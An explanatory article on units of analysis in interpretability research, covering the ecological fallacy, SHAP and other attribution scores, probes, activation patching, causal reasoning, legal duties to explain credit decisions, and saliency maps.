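# Units of analysis in interpretability: what methods measure and what their claims are about

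## Background: the units an interpretability result can be about

Interpretability research tries to explain how a machine-learning model gets from an input to an output. Its methods produce numbers that describe one decision, a collection of decisions, a part of the model, or the whole model. Readers can draw wrong conclusions if they take a number as a description of something other than what was measured.

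Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications. It rejects an applicant, who asks for the reason, which the law in some countries requires the bank to give. The bank answers that income has the largest effect on the model's scores. That may well be true, but it describes thousands of past applications taken together. Across those applications, income moves the score by 20 points on average, and missed payments by only 5, because few people have missed any. This applicant has an ordinary income, which doesn't change the score, and four missed payments, which lower it by 60 points, so the bank has given the wrong reason.

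An answer about the applicant's own case gives the factors that raised or lowered that person's chance of approval. In an example from *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2022), one person's income and age raise the chance, and having four children lowers it. The two kinds of answer can also disagree on real data. For one prediction on a set of German credit records, *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022) reports strong support from a combination of three variables whose importance over the whole dataset was not high.

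### The units, and two ways to confuse them

The *unit measured* is what a method's number describes, and the *unit claimed* is what the conclusion is about. Six units cover most of what interpretability researchers publish.

| Unit | What it is | A number that describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word, the step in which a language model reads and writes | The probability the model gave to "Paris" as the next token |
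| Response | Everything the model writes in reply to one prompt | A detector's score for how deceptive that reply is |
| Dataset or task | A set of inputs, or the wider class of inputs it stands for | Accuracy on 1,000 test questions |
| Layer or component | One stage of the model's calculation, or a smaller part of a stage | How well a classifier can tell the language of a text from layer 12 |
| Model | One trained system | The share of harmful requests it refuses in use |
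| Training method | A recipe for producing models | The share of models from that recipe that show some behaviour |

An *instance* is one input with the model's output on it. Usually that means a prediction or a response, and sometimes a single token.

Layers and components fit a little awkwardly into the list. Researchers have to run particular inputs through a layer to measure it, so the result describes the layer on those inputs and may change with others. Training methods are the hardest unit to draw conclusions about, since even a thoroughly studied model is only one example of what its training method produces.

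Error rates can differ greatly even between units in neighbouring rows of the table. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one token in about 87% of harmless responses that are 200 tokens long (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). Its false positive rate is therefore 1% when each token counts as a case, but about 87% when each response does.

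The bank made a mistaken *aggregate-to-instance inference* when it drew a conclusion about one instance from a figure averaged over many. An *instance-to-aggregate inference* generalizes from one instance to many. For example, an analyst might find that a model classified one photograph by its background and conclude that the model ignores the animals in its pictures.

### The ecological fallacy

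Social scientists encountered the first of these errors long before interpretability research existed. Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* compared two ways of relating foreign birth to illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Both used the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 (one quantity always falls as the other rises) to +1 (they always rise together). Across states, the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Across individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.118. Of the 13.2 million foreign-born people aged ten and over, 9.9% could not read and write, compared with 3.1% of the native-born.

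Both figures describe the same population, but they differ because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born were more literate. (A 2011 recheck found that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data. The corrected state figure is −0.46, still negative.) A state's two percentages also don't show whether its illiterate residents are foreign-born. If 10% of a state's residents are foreign-born and 5% are illiterate, all of the illiterate residents could be foreign-born, or none of them.

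Robinson showed that the correlation across areas depends on the correlation across individuals, the average correlation inside each area, and how unevenly the two properties are spread across areas. Redrawing the areas can therefore change the correlation even if the individuals stay the same. Grouping people into nine large regions instead of states changed it from −0.526 to −0.619. Statisticians now call drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures the *ecological fallacy*, after the areas, or "ecological" units, of the original studies.

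Loney and Nagelkerke (2014), in *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, point out that aggregation often just magnifies or dilutes a relation that individuals really do show, without reversing its sign. They worry more about relations that are reversed or wholly spurious. They also list curved relations as a cause of differences between aggregate and individual results, because the average outcome then differs from the outcome for an average case. This cause matters for neural networks, which are highly non-linear.

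A correlation across a group of people can also reverse within each person. Hamaker and Hoekstra (2025), in *Ecological fallacy*, use typing as their example. People who type fast make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they are better typists, yet any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Advice to type faster to make fewer mistakes would rest on a sound correlation but fail for nearly everyone who followed it. Hamaker and Hoekstra add that this error often shows in the grammar, as when researchers report a finding about adolescents in the plural, then explain it by what goes on in *the* adolescent.

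The reverse error is to generalize from one person to a whole population. Hamaker and Hoekstra consider it rare in psychology. It is more tempting in interpretability, where one vivid example takes minutes to produce and fits on a page. Studying individuals also can't reveal properties that belong only to groups. Loney and Nagelkerke give the example of living in a democracy, which is a fact about a society. Accuracy and false positive rates are also group properties, because a detector can only be right or wrong on a single response.

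### What the main methods measure

A neural network is a calculation done in stages called *layers*. In an example from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), the first layer turns an input X into a list of numbers H₁, the second turns H₁ into H₂, and the last turns H₂ into the output Y. H₁ and H₂ are *activations*, the lists of numbers that layers produce while processing an input. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the constants of the calculation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens the parameters to a compiled computer program that a researcher has to reverse engineer. Activations are then like the computer's memory during one run, because they change with every input while the program stays the same. A language model produces one activation for each token at each layer, so a 50-layer model produces 10,000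 activations for a 200-token response, each specific to one token in one text.

An *attribution* is a score for how much an input variable, such as income or a pixel, contributed to an output. One method changes the variable slightly and measures how fast the output changes. Another removes the variable and measures the difference in the output. A *saliency map* displays the scores over an image. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) distinguishes local scores, which depend on the model and the particular input, from global scores, which depend on the model alone. In a medical model, age would have one global score and a separate local score for each patient. In practice, however, analysts often compute global scores by averaging over a dataset, so the ranking of variables can change with the dataset even when the model stays the same. Local scores also depend on the analyst's choices,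 such as what to put in place of a removed variable.

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property off a model's activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one. The researcher collects the layer-12 activations for texts whose sentiment is known, trains a classifier to label them "positive" or "negative", and finds that it is right on 92% of texts it has not seen. That 92% describes layer 12 on that test set as a whole. Many papers instead report the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which also describes a set of cases. The probe gives each text its own score, but neither accuracy nor AUROC guarantees that the score for a particular text is correct. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the information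 from the activations, not that the model uses it.

*Activation patching* goes further by changing the model's activations. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the steps. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input, and saves an activation from the source run. The researcher then runs the base input again, swaps in the saved activation at the same place, and lets the calculation continue. The effect is the difference between the patched output and the original output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) gives an example in which the base input is "The key", the source input is "The keys", and the output of interest is the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". If patching one place sharply lowers that difference, that place carries information about singular and plural. Each pair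 of inputs has its own effect, but papers generally report the average over many pairs.

Some interventions are the same for every input. A *steering vector* is a fixed direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way, such as towards refusing requests. Researchers usually measure how much the rate of a behaviour changes over a set of prompts.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. They typically look for it by patching or removing parts one at a time and keeping those that affect the model's behaviour on a chosen set of prompts. A circuit's *faithfulness* measures how much of the full model's behaviour remains when the researcher removes everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness is usually averaged over the prompts, so it describes the task as that set represents it. Joshi and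 colleagues note that other subsets may produce the same behaviour, so high faithfulness does not show that the circuit is the only one.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each direction is a *dictionary feature*. Standard training minimises the error in rebuilding the original activation plus a penalty that grows with the strength of the dictionary features in use. A person or another language model usually gives each dictionary feature a short verbal label, such as "legal language", after reading the passages where it fires. The three resulting measurements have different units of analysis. Firing strength is measured on one token. Papers normally report the rebuilding error as an average over a large body of text. A label's score measures how well the label predicts firing across a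 set of fresh passages, so a label with a good score may still poorly describe what the dictionary feature is doing in one particular sentence.

### Three questions about cause

Knowing the unit is only half of reading such a number. The other half is knowing what question the experiment asked. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels, which later writers call a ladder:

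- Association: does A go with B across cases? Pearl's notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurs.
- Intervention: does changing A change B? This is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x.
- Counterfactual: in a case that has already happened, would changing A have changed B? This is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have followed from x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

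"Does aspirin cure headaches?" is a question about intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped *my* headache?" is a counterfactual question. In Pearl's scheme, information from a lower level is not enough on its own to answer a question at a higher one. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records which customers buy toothpaste and floss together, but not what would happen if it doubled its prices.

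Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. A probe can show that certain activations correlate with refusal. An experiment that overwrites those activations on a few hundred prompts can show that doing so changes the refusal rate. But if the model complied with one harmful prompt, a safety team will want to know what change in the activations would have made it refuse *that* prompt, and they can't learn this from the probe's accuracy or the shift in the refusal rate.

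The last two levels also tend to differ in their unit. According to *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), interventions often estimate an effect for a population, while counterfactuals concern an individual. But a researcher can intervene on a single instance and report the effect for that instance alone.

### Why a single input is easier to study than a single person

With people, a counterfactual about an individual runs into a wall. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit u as

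Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u),

the outcome for u with the treatment minus the outcome for the same u without it. Nobody can observe both. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Statisticians get round it by changing the unit: they give the treatment to some people and withhold it from others, and estimate the average effect over the group, E(Yₜ − Y꜀). Medicine and social science work with averages largely because the individual effects are out of reach.

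Neural networks mostly escape the problem. A researcher can run an input, put everything back as it was, change one activation and run the same input again. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* states outright that fixing the input and the intervention determines all the activations and the output, with no randomness. Holland allows that a person who flicks a light switch may feel sure of both outcomes, lit and unlit, so long as the light has not been flickering by itself. The same reasoning applies to a network's forward pass, one run of the calculation from input to output, because it does not vary by itself. The researcher also knows how every part of the network is connected. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) treats the network's own graph of computations as the causal graph, which researchers in medicine would have to guess at.

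Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that ordinary patching does not amount to a counterfactual, because a counterfactual also requires specifying what stays fixed and how any hidden factors would have responded. This objection seems to have little force against a narrow enough claim about one forward pass. The input and the parameters determine everything in that pass, so "with this activation in place of that one, the output would have been Rome" is the result of a calculation. The objection has more force against broader claims. "Had the model not recognised the request as harmful" does not specify a particular replacement, and swapping one activation for another may change several things besides the recognition.

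Text generation is also random, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore give two different responses, so if a researcher intervenes and gets a new response, part of the difference may be due to chance. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) describes a way to hold the randomness fixed. It treats the draw as adding a random number to each token's score and taking the token with the highest total. The researcher works out which random numbers are consistent with the response the model actually gave, then reuses them in the changed model. This gives an estimate of how that particular response would have read after the intervention, but not a certain answer, because many sets of random numbers could have produced the original text.

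So effects on single instances are often there for the computing, and researchers still publish averages. There is good reason to. A claim about a task needs a figure for the task, and nobody can read a hundred thousand separate effects. But an average can conceal everything that happened underneath it. Suppose an intervention on one component adds 2 to the model's output score on 50 inputs and subtracts 2 on another 50. The average effect is

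(50 × 2 + 50 × (−2)) / 100 = 0.

The component looks irrelevant from that figure alone, but the intervention made a difference on every input. A colleague who tried a single input would report +2 or −2, and either would be wrong as a statement about the hundred. The average absolute change is 2, which would have shown that the component matters. So would the hundred separate effects, which the researcher had to compute to get the average. In a drug trial where half the patients got better by 2 and half got worse by 2, the treated and untreated groups would be expected to have the same average, and the data would not show any individual patient's effect.

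## Importance of input variables: whole-dataset rankings and single predictions

The bank in the loan example answered one rejected customer with an average over thousands of applications. Such an average usually comes from permutation importance, partial dependence or the mean absolute SHAP value. The Shapley value measures how much each variable contributed to a single prediction, which is closer to what the customer asked for.

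### How the four scores work

To find a variable's *permutation importance*, an analyst measures the model's error on a test set, shuffles that variable's column so that each row receives another row's value, and measures the error again. The score is the increase in error. If the model does not use the variable, its predictions stay the same and the score is zero. The score describes one model on one test set and gives no information about any particular row.

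Shuffling can also create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) notes that the score then depends on how the model treats inputs far from its training data. The paper also gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when variables carry nearly the same information. For example, if salary and income tax rise and fall together, one training run may produce a model that relies on salary, and the next an equally good model that relies on tax. A bank that retrains its model every quarter therefore needs a new ranking each time.

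A *partial dependence* curve shows how the model's average output changes with one variable. The analyst sets income to 20,000 for every applicant in the dataset, leaves the other variables unchanged, and averages the outputs. Repeating this at 30,000, 40,000 and so on gives the curve. Each point is an average over the whole dataset, so the curve may not match how any single applicant's score responds to income.

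The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. SHAP, the version in common use, treats the input variables as the players. The winnings are the gap between this prediction and the average prediction. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To score payment history, the software has to compare the model's output with and without it. Most models can't run with a blank, so the software fills the gaps with values from other people, who make up the *background dataset*. It works as follows:

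1. Choose a set S of the other variables, say savings alone, and keep the applicant's own values for them.
2. Fill in everything else from a background row and run the model. Repeat for many rows and average the outputs. Call the result v(S).
3. Put the applicant's own payment history back as well, and compute the new average, v(S ∪ {i}).
4. Take the difference, then average such differences over every possible set S.

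In symbols, with d variables, the score of variable i for input x is

φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the variables in which exactly the members of S come before i. One applicant's scores add up to the model's output for that applicant minus its average output over the background. The unit is one prediction, measured against a particular group of other people.

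The number of sets doubles with each added variable, so with 79 variables there are about 3 × 10²³ sets for each score. Most software samples a small fraction of them. For models built from decision trees, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that calculates the scores exactly in reasonable time.

The *mean absolute SHAP value* turns these single-prediction scores into a ranking. The analyst computes a variable's Shapley value for every row in a dataset, drops the minus signs and takes the average, so the result describes the model on that dataset. Dropping the signs stops positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also removes the direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a variable can rank first and have no overall direction. In their example, the output depends on the variable's square, so very low and very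 high values both raise it. A ranking that puts income first therefore doesn't show whether earning more would help an applicant.

### Two small models

Take a model f = x₁ + 10x₃, where x₁ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Independently of that, x₃ is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. When a model simply adds up separate terms, each variable's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average. The average of x₁ is 0, so x₁ always scores +1 or −1, and its mean absolute value is 1. The average of 10x₃ is 0.1, so x₃ scores 9.9 when it is present and −0.1 when it is absent. Its mean absolute value is

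0.01 × 9.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.198.

The ranking gives x₁ about five times the importance of x₃. That order is right for 99% of cases, but in the other 1% x₃ matters nearly ten times as much as x₁. To match x₁ in the ranking, x₃ would have to be present in about 5.3% of cases.

A ranking that is wrong in only 1% of cases can be wrong in every case that needs explaining. Suppose f is a risk score and the bank rejects everyone above 5. Applicants score −1 or 1 without x₃ and 9 or 11 with it, so every rejected applicant has x₃. The top-ranked variable is the main one for 99% of all applicants but for none of the rejected ones, who are the people asking for a reason.

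The second model is f = x₁·x₂, with both variables independently +1 or −1. Setting x₁ to 1 for everyone gives an output of x₂, and setting it to −1 gives −x₂. Both average zero, so the partial dependence curve for x₁ is flat, even though changing x₁ reverses the sign of the output in every case.

The Shapley values do detect this. The average output is 0 when at most one variable is known and x₁x₂ when both are. So x₁ adds 0 if it is revealed first and x₁x₂ if it is revealed second. Its score is the average of the two, which is +0.5 or −0.5, and the same is true of x₂. The score for x₁ is its share of the difference between the output and the average output, not the effect of changing x₁, which would move the output by 2.

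| Score | Unit measured | f = x₁ + 10x₃ | f = x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance (squared error) | Model on a test set | 2 for x₁, 1.98 for x₃ | 2 for each |
| Partial dependence | Average over a dataset at each value | Rises by 2 for x₁, by 10 for x₃ | Flat for both |
| Shapley value | One prediction against a background | ±1 for x₁; 9.9 or −0.1 for x₃ | ±0.5 for each |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Model on a dataset | 1 for x₁, 0.198 for x₃ | 0.5 for each |

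The permutation figures assume that the model made no errors before the shuffling. Squaring the errors gives rare, large ones a lot of weight, so x₃ comes out almost level with x₁. With absolute errors, the figures would be 1 for x₁ and 0.198 for x₃, the same as for SHAP. Changing only the measure of error can therefore change the ratio between two variables' importance fivefold in whole-dataset rankings of the same model.

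### Rare effects in mortality data

Lundberg and colleagues found the first model's pattern in real medical data. They trained a tree-based model on 14,407 people from a US health survey of the early 1970s, using 79 variables to predict the risk of death over the next twenty years. For each variable, they drew a bar showing the mean absolute SHAP value and, in a plot beside it, a dot for every person, placed according to how far the variable moved that person's predicted risk.

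For many medical test results, the dots had a long tail on one side because the result made little difference to most people's predicted risk but raised it a great deal for a few. A bar chart can't show this, because its one number combines how strong an effect is with how common it is. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that a variable of low global importance can be extremely important for specific people. The rare effects always raised the predicted risk, which they take to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long.

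Many participants had a systolic blood pressure of 180, which raised the model's predicted risk more for the young than for the old, so any single number for the effect of that reading would have been wrong for at least one group.

Averages also hid a data error. In a model that predicted the length of hospital procedures, the researchers swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the input variables, the plot for one of the two rooms clearly showed when the swap began.

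### Discarding variables with low scores

Scientists often drop the variables at the bottom of a SHAP ranking. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found that this isn't safe, even when a variable's average SHAP value is exactly zero. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output visibly changes with the first variable, yet that variable's Shapley value is zero at every point on the ring.

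This can happen because SHAP combines values from different rows. A point that has the horizontal position of one point on a ring and the vertical position of another may lie in the empty middle. The model still gives an output there, and its outputs in such empty regions can cancel the variable's effect on the real data. The researchers deliberately searched for such a model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, only that it can.

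They fix this by shuffling every column of the data independently before running SHAP, then using the shuffled rows both as the background and as the cases to average over. These rows also cover the empty middle of the ring. If a variable's mean absolute SHAP value over these rows is at most ε, and the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, some function that ignores the variable matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. The result also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular sampling method, with a small extra error term.

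The guarantee weakens quickly as variables are added. With 10 variables and an average score of 0.0001, the mean squared error is below 0.01. With 79 variables, the average score has to be under about 0.00004 before the guarantee improves on guessing 0.5 every time. The guarantee also covers only the average error over artificial rows. Dropping a variable that changes the output from 0 to 1 for one person in 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error, so an analyst relying on the guarantee could drop it and get that person's prediction completely wrong.

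A more common overreach is to draw conclusions about the world from explanations of a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one input). About 42.5% of them treated the scores as evidence about the data, for example about what customers want. In simulations where the truth about the data was known, explanations could be wrong about it even when the model predicted well.

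A model can make good use of a variable that has no relation to the outcome. Suppose a blood test reads higher in the morning. The time of day has nothing to do with the disease, but a good model will use it to correct the reading. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists permutation importance, partial dependence and SHAP among the methods that assign importance to such variables. That importance accurately describes the model, but it doesn't show that the disease depends on the time of day.

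### How local is a local score?

The Shapley value is a local score, but step 2 of its calculation uses other people's data, so the value can change even when the applicant, the model and the prediction stay the same.

In the first small model, the score for x₃ depends heavily on the background. An applicant who has x₃ gets a score of 9.9 for it when 1% of the background also has it. The score falls to 5 if half the background has it, and to 0 if the bank compares the applicant only with other rejected applicants, all of whom have x₃. All three scores are calculated correctly, but the first is for explaining why this applicant differs from applicants in general, the second from a mixed group, and the third from other people the bank turned down.

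Sampling adds noise on top of that choice. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on fixed models with fresh random backgrounds of 100 rows. On one large credit dataset, with a neural network, the top variable differed between two runs in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top variable ranked first in about 96–97% of runs. Some of the variation came from the software's sampling of the sets S, which the researchers could not fully control. The 42.9% is an average over thousands of applicants, so the top variable may stay the same for some applicants and change with every run for others.

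More consistent scores aren't necessarily closer to the intended ones. Replacing the 100 random rows with 100 cluster averages made the runs agree much better, but it also changed what the scores measured. On a decision tree trained on the same credit data, the top three variables found using cluster averages differed substantially from those found using the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

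SHAP can even credit a variable that the model did not use for the input in question. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model whose output is x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or below, and x₃ + x₄ otherwise. For an input with x₆ below zero, x₃ does not affect the output. But some of the sets S leave out x₆, and the software fills it in from the background, which switches the model to x₃ + x₄ half the time. If the variables are independent and average zero, x₁ gets a score of ¾x₁ and x₃ a score of ¼x₃. When x₁ = 0.2 and x₃ = 0.8, the unused x₃ therefore scores 0.20, higher than the 0.15 for x₁.

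### Same behaviour nearby, different scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this dependence on distant data. The theorem covers all methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the background. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each variable, each variable's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight path from a reference input to the real one.

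The theorem concerns one input, one of its variables, and a range of values around the present one. It makes two assumptions:

- The background includes some values of the variable outside that range.
- The models under consideration include functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be.

For any behaviour inside the range and any number, there is a model that behaves that way inside the range and in which the variable has that number as its score. The variable's score can therefore differ between two models that behave identically near an applicant, or be the same for two models that behave in opposite ways there.

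The reason is easiest to see with a single variable, whose score is the output minus the average output. Suppose two models both give an applicant 0.6, and in both a little more income would raise that figure. The first model's average output over the background data is 0.4, so income scores +0.2. The second gives high earners higher outputs and averages 0.8, so income scores −0.2. More income would raise the applicant's output under both models, even though its score in the second is negative.

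Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user who sees only the scores can't be sure of beating random guesses about what the model does near the input. This is a worst-case result over a class of models, and the scores could be much more informative for a particular trained model, so they also tested trained networks, ten on each of eight datasets. For a sample of inputs, they changed one variable at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the model's output. They then checked whether the scores could predict both which direction of change would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all.

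SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that use only the area around the input, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where the scores form a saliency map, every method was close to chance.

### Replies and repairs

One reply is that SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that attributions have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, such as the reference and the way of filling in missing values, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those assumptions. This is a fair defence of SHAP values, but even full reporting of the assumptions doesn't tell an applicant what would have changed the decision.

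Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly, by running the model on changed inputs. A bank that wants to know whether another 2,000 of income would have led to a loan can run the model with the higher income. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of variables the question covers at once. For ten variables, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time without false alarms, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

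Other researchers have changed the scores. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives its own proof that scores for single variables can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and shows that scores for whole groups can succeed in those cases.

Amoukou and Brunel score regions of the data instead. Their method measures, for every row, how much worse the prediction gets without each variable. It then groups rows with similar results and gives each row the average scores of its group. They tested it on the model with the switch, measuring what share of the variables actually in use were ranked at the top. The regional method found 97% of them, LIME 53% and SHAP 41%. A single ranking for the whole dataset found 50%, more than SHAP found by scoring each row separately. The regional method's figure fell to 67% on the hardest of their three artificial models.

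A regional score is still an average, but over a smaller and more uniform set. It works only if each group is uniform, which an analyst can check from the spread of scores within the group. Amoukou and Brunel also describe a case where the basic version fails because the sign of one variable reverses the effect of another, as in the small model f = x₁·x₂. Removing either variable increases the squared error by the same amount in every row, so the method puts all the rows in one group when there are two. Adding a signed measure of the change separates them.

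Effect plots can also show when their average is misleading. The simplest way is to draw a separate curve for every row on top of the partial dependence curve. For f = x₁·x₂, half the curves would slope up and half down, with the flat average between them. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, instead measure how fast the output changes with the variable in each row, and plot the average and standard deviation of these slopes. In their example, x₂ has a slope of +5 when x₃ is above zero and −5 when it is below. The average slope is 0 and the standard deviation is 5, a clear sign that the average doesn't describe any of the rows.

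Gkolemis and colleagues' plot for x₃ is less convincing. It shows a zero effect with zero spread, which they read as confirmation that x₃ is unrelated to the output. But for a row with x₂ = 0.5, moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it raises the output by 5. The method misses this jump because it measures only slopes, and the slope is zero on both sides. Unless a method can detect the kind of effect in question, a small spread is not good evidence that an average applies to single cases.

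*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but removes the distant background. It varies the input slightly at random, measures the variance of the output, and then measures how much that variance falls when one variable is fixed at its real value. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not cover these scores, because they add up to the output's variance near the input rather than to its gap from a distant average. Variance has no direction, so the scores can't show whether a variable helped or harmed the applicant. The analyst also has to choose how large the random changes should be.

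### What the law asks for

Legal duties to explain also differ in their unit of analysis. Annex IV of the EU's AI Act lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in its technical documentation, and most credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk. The list includes the system's general logic and algorithms, what it is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters, all of which are facts about the system. Permutation importance or mean absolute SHAP values could support the part about parameters, as long as the provider names the dataset and shows the spread around each average. One applicant's Shapley values could not support it, because they describe a single prediction.

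Article 86 of the same Act concerns a decision about one person. Anyone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation using it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Shapley values with a stated background could help explain the main elements, but a whole-dataset ranking could not. The system's role also depends on how staff used its output, which none of these scores measures.

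Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both provisions were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so the documentation duty may take effect for providers later than that.

EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Running the model again with the changed data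 would show this, whereas SHAP values can't reliably do so.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to the specific principal reasons for the decision. A lender can't just tell them they missed the qualifying score. The official commentary lets lenders choose how to select the reasons and gives two acceptable methods for scoring systems. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or for those who only just passed.

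Shapley values suit this duty well, because they too compare one applicant with a group. But the commentary's two methods correspond to different backgrounds, which can lead to different reasons. Suppose an applicant has a short credit history, as do most people who only just pass. The short history may be the main reason for the rejection when the applicant is compared with all applicants, but it may not be listed at all when the comparison is with those who only just passed.

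## Saliency maps: from one picture to a claim about the model

A photograph has thousands of input variables, at least one per pixel, and a single pixel means little on its own. Researchers therefore look at the attributions together, as a saliency map or heatmap. Because heatmaps are easy to read, people may mistake a few of them for a description of the whole model.

### How to compute a heatmap

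An image classifier gives every class a score. A *gradient map* for one photograph and the class "horse" shows how fast the "horse" score would change with a small change in each pixel. The value for pixel i is ∂S/∂xᵢ, where S is the "horse" score and x is the photograph. A map for "dog" on the same photograph would use the "dog" score and could look quite different.

The gradient can miss an important pixel. Suppose a score depends on one pixel, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The score rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. If the pixel is white, its gradient is zero, even though turning it black would lower the score from 1 to 0.

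*Integrated gradients* avoids this by comparing the photograph with a *baseline* image x̄, often a black one. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its two values:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is how far the blend has gone. The values for all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄). If "horse" scores 9 on the photograph and 2 on the black image, the map divides up the difference of 7. It describes one output for one class, relative to one baseline. (Researchers also use the formula to score parts of a model instead of pixels.)

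In the one-pixel example, the white pixel scores 1 against a black baseline but 0 against a mid-grey one, because the model's output is the same for grey and white. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, however the model uses it. This is a drawback for X-rays, where a dark area can matter to the diagnosis. Sarpong and Commey list the average image, a random training example and a blurred copy of the input as alternative baselines.

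Explanations also depend on the choice of method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Users may also have a different question from the one a map answers. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "why this class?" from "why this class and not that one?", and questions about a narrow class from questions about a broad group.

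### A few heatmaps and a claim about the model

*TrustNet*, a paper on a model that detects strokes in CT scans, is a typical example of generalizing from instances to the aggregate. The researchers drew heatmaps for six randomly chosen scans. Where the model had detected a stroke, the heatmaps lay over the visible damage, and the researchers took this to indicate that "the model's decision is driven by the actual brain ischemic lesion".

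The six scans also included missed strokes, false alarms and healthy patients, so at most three were detected strokes. Picking scans at random avoids choosing the prettiest maps, but three cases are very few. If the model relied on a shortcut for 30% of its detections, a random sample of three would include none of those about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).

Many images also don't contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that a model's heatmaps can look valid on these images even if the model uses the shortcut on others. When a cue appears in 1% of images, an analyst has to look at 299 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and then has to recognise it.

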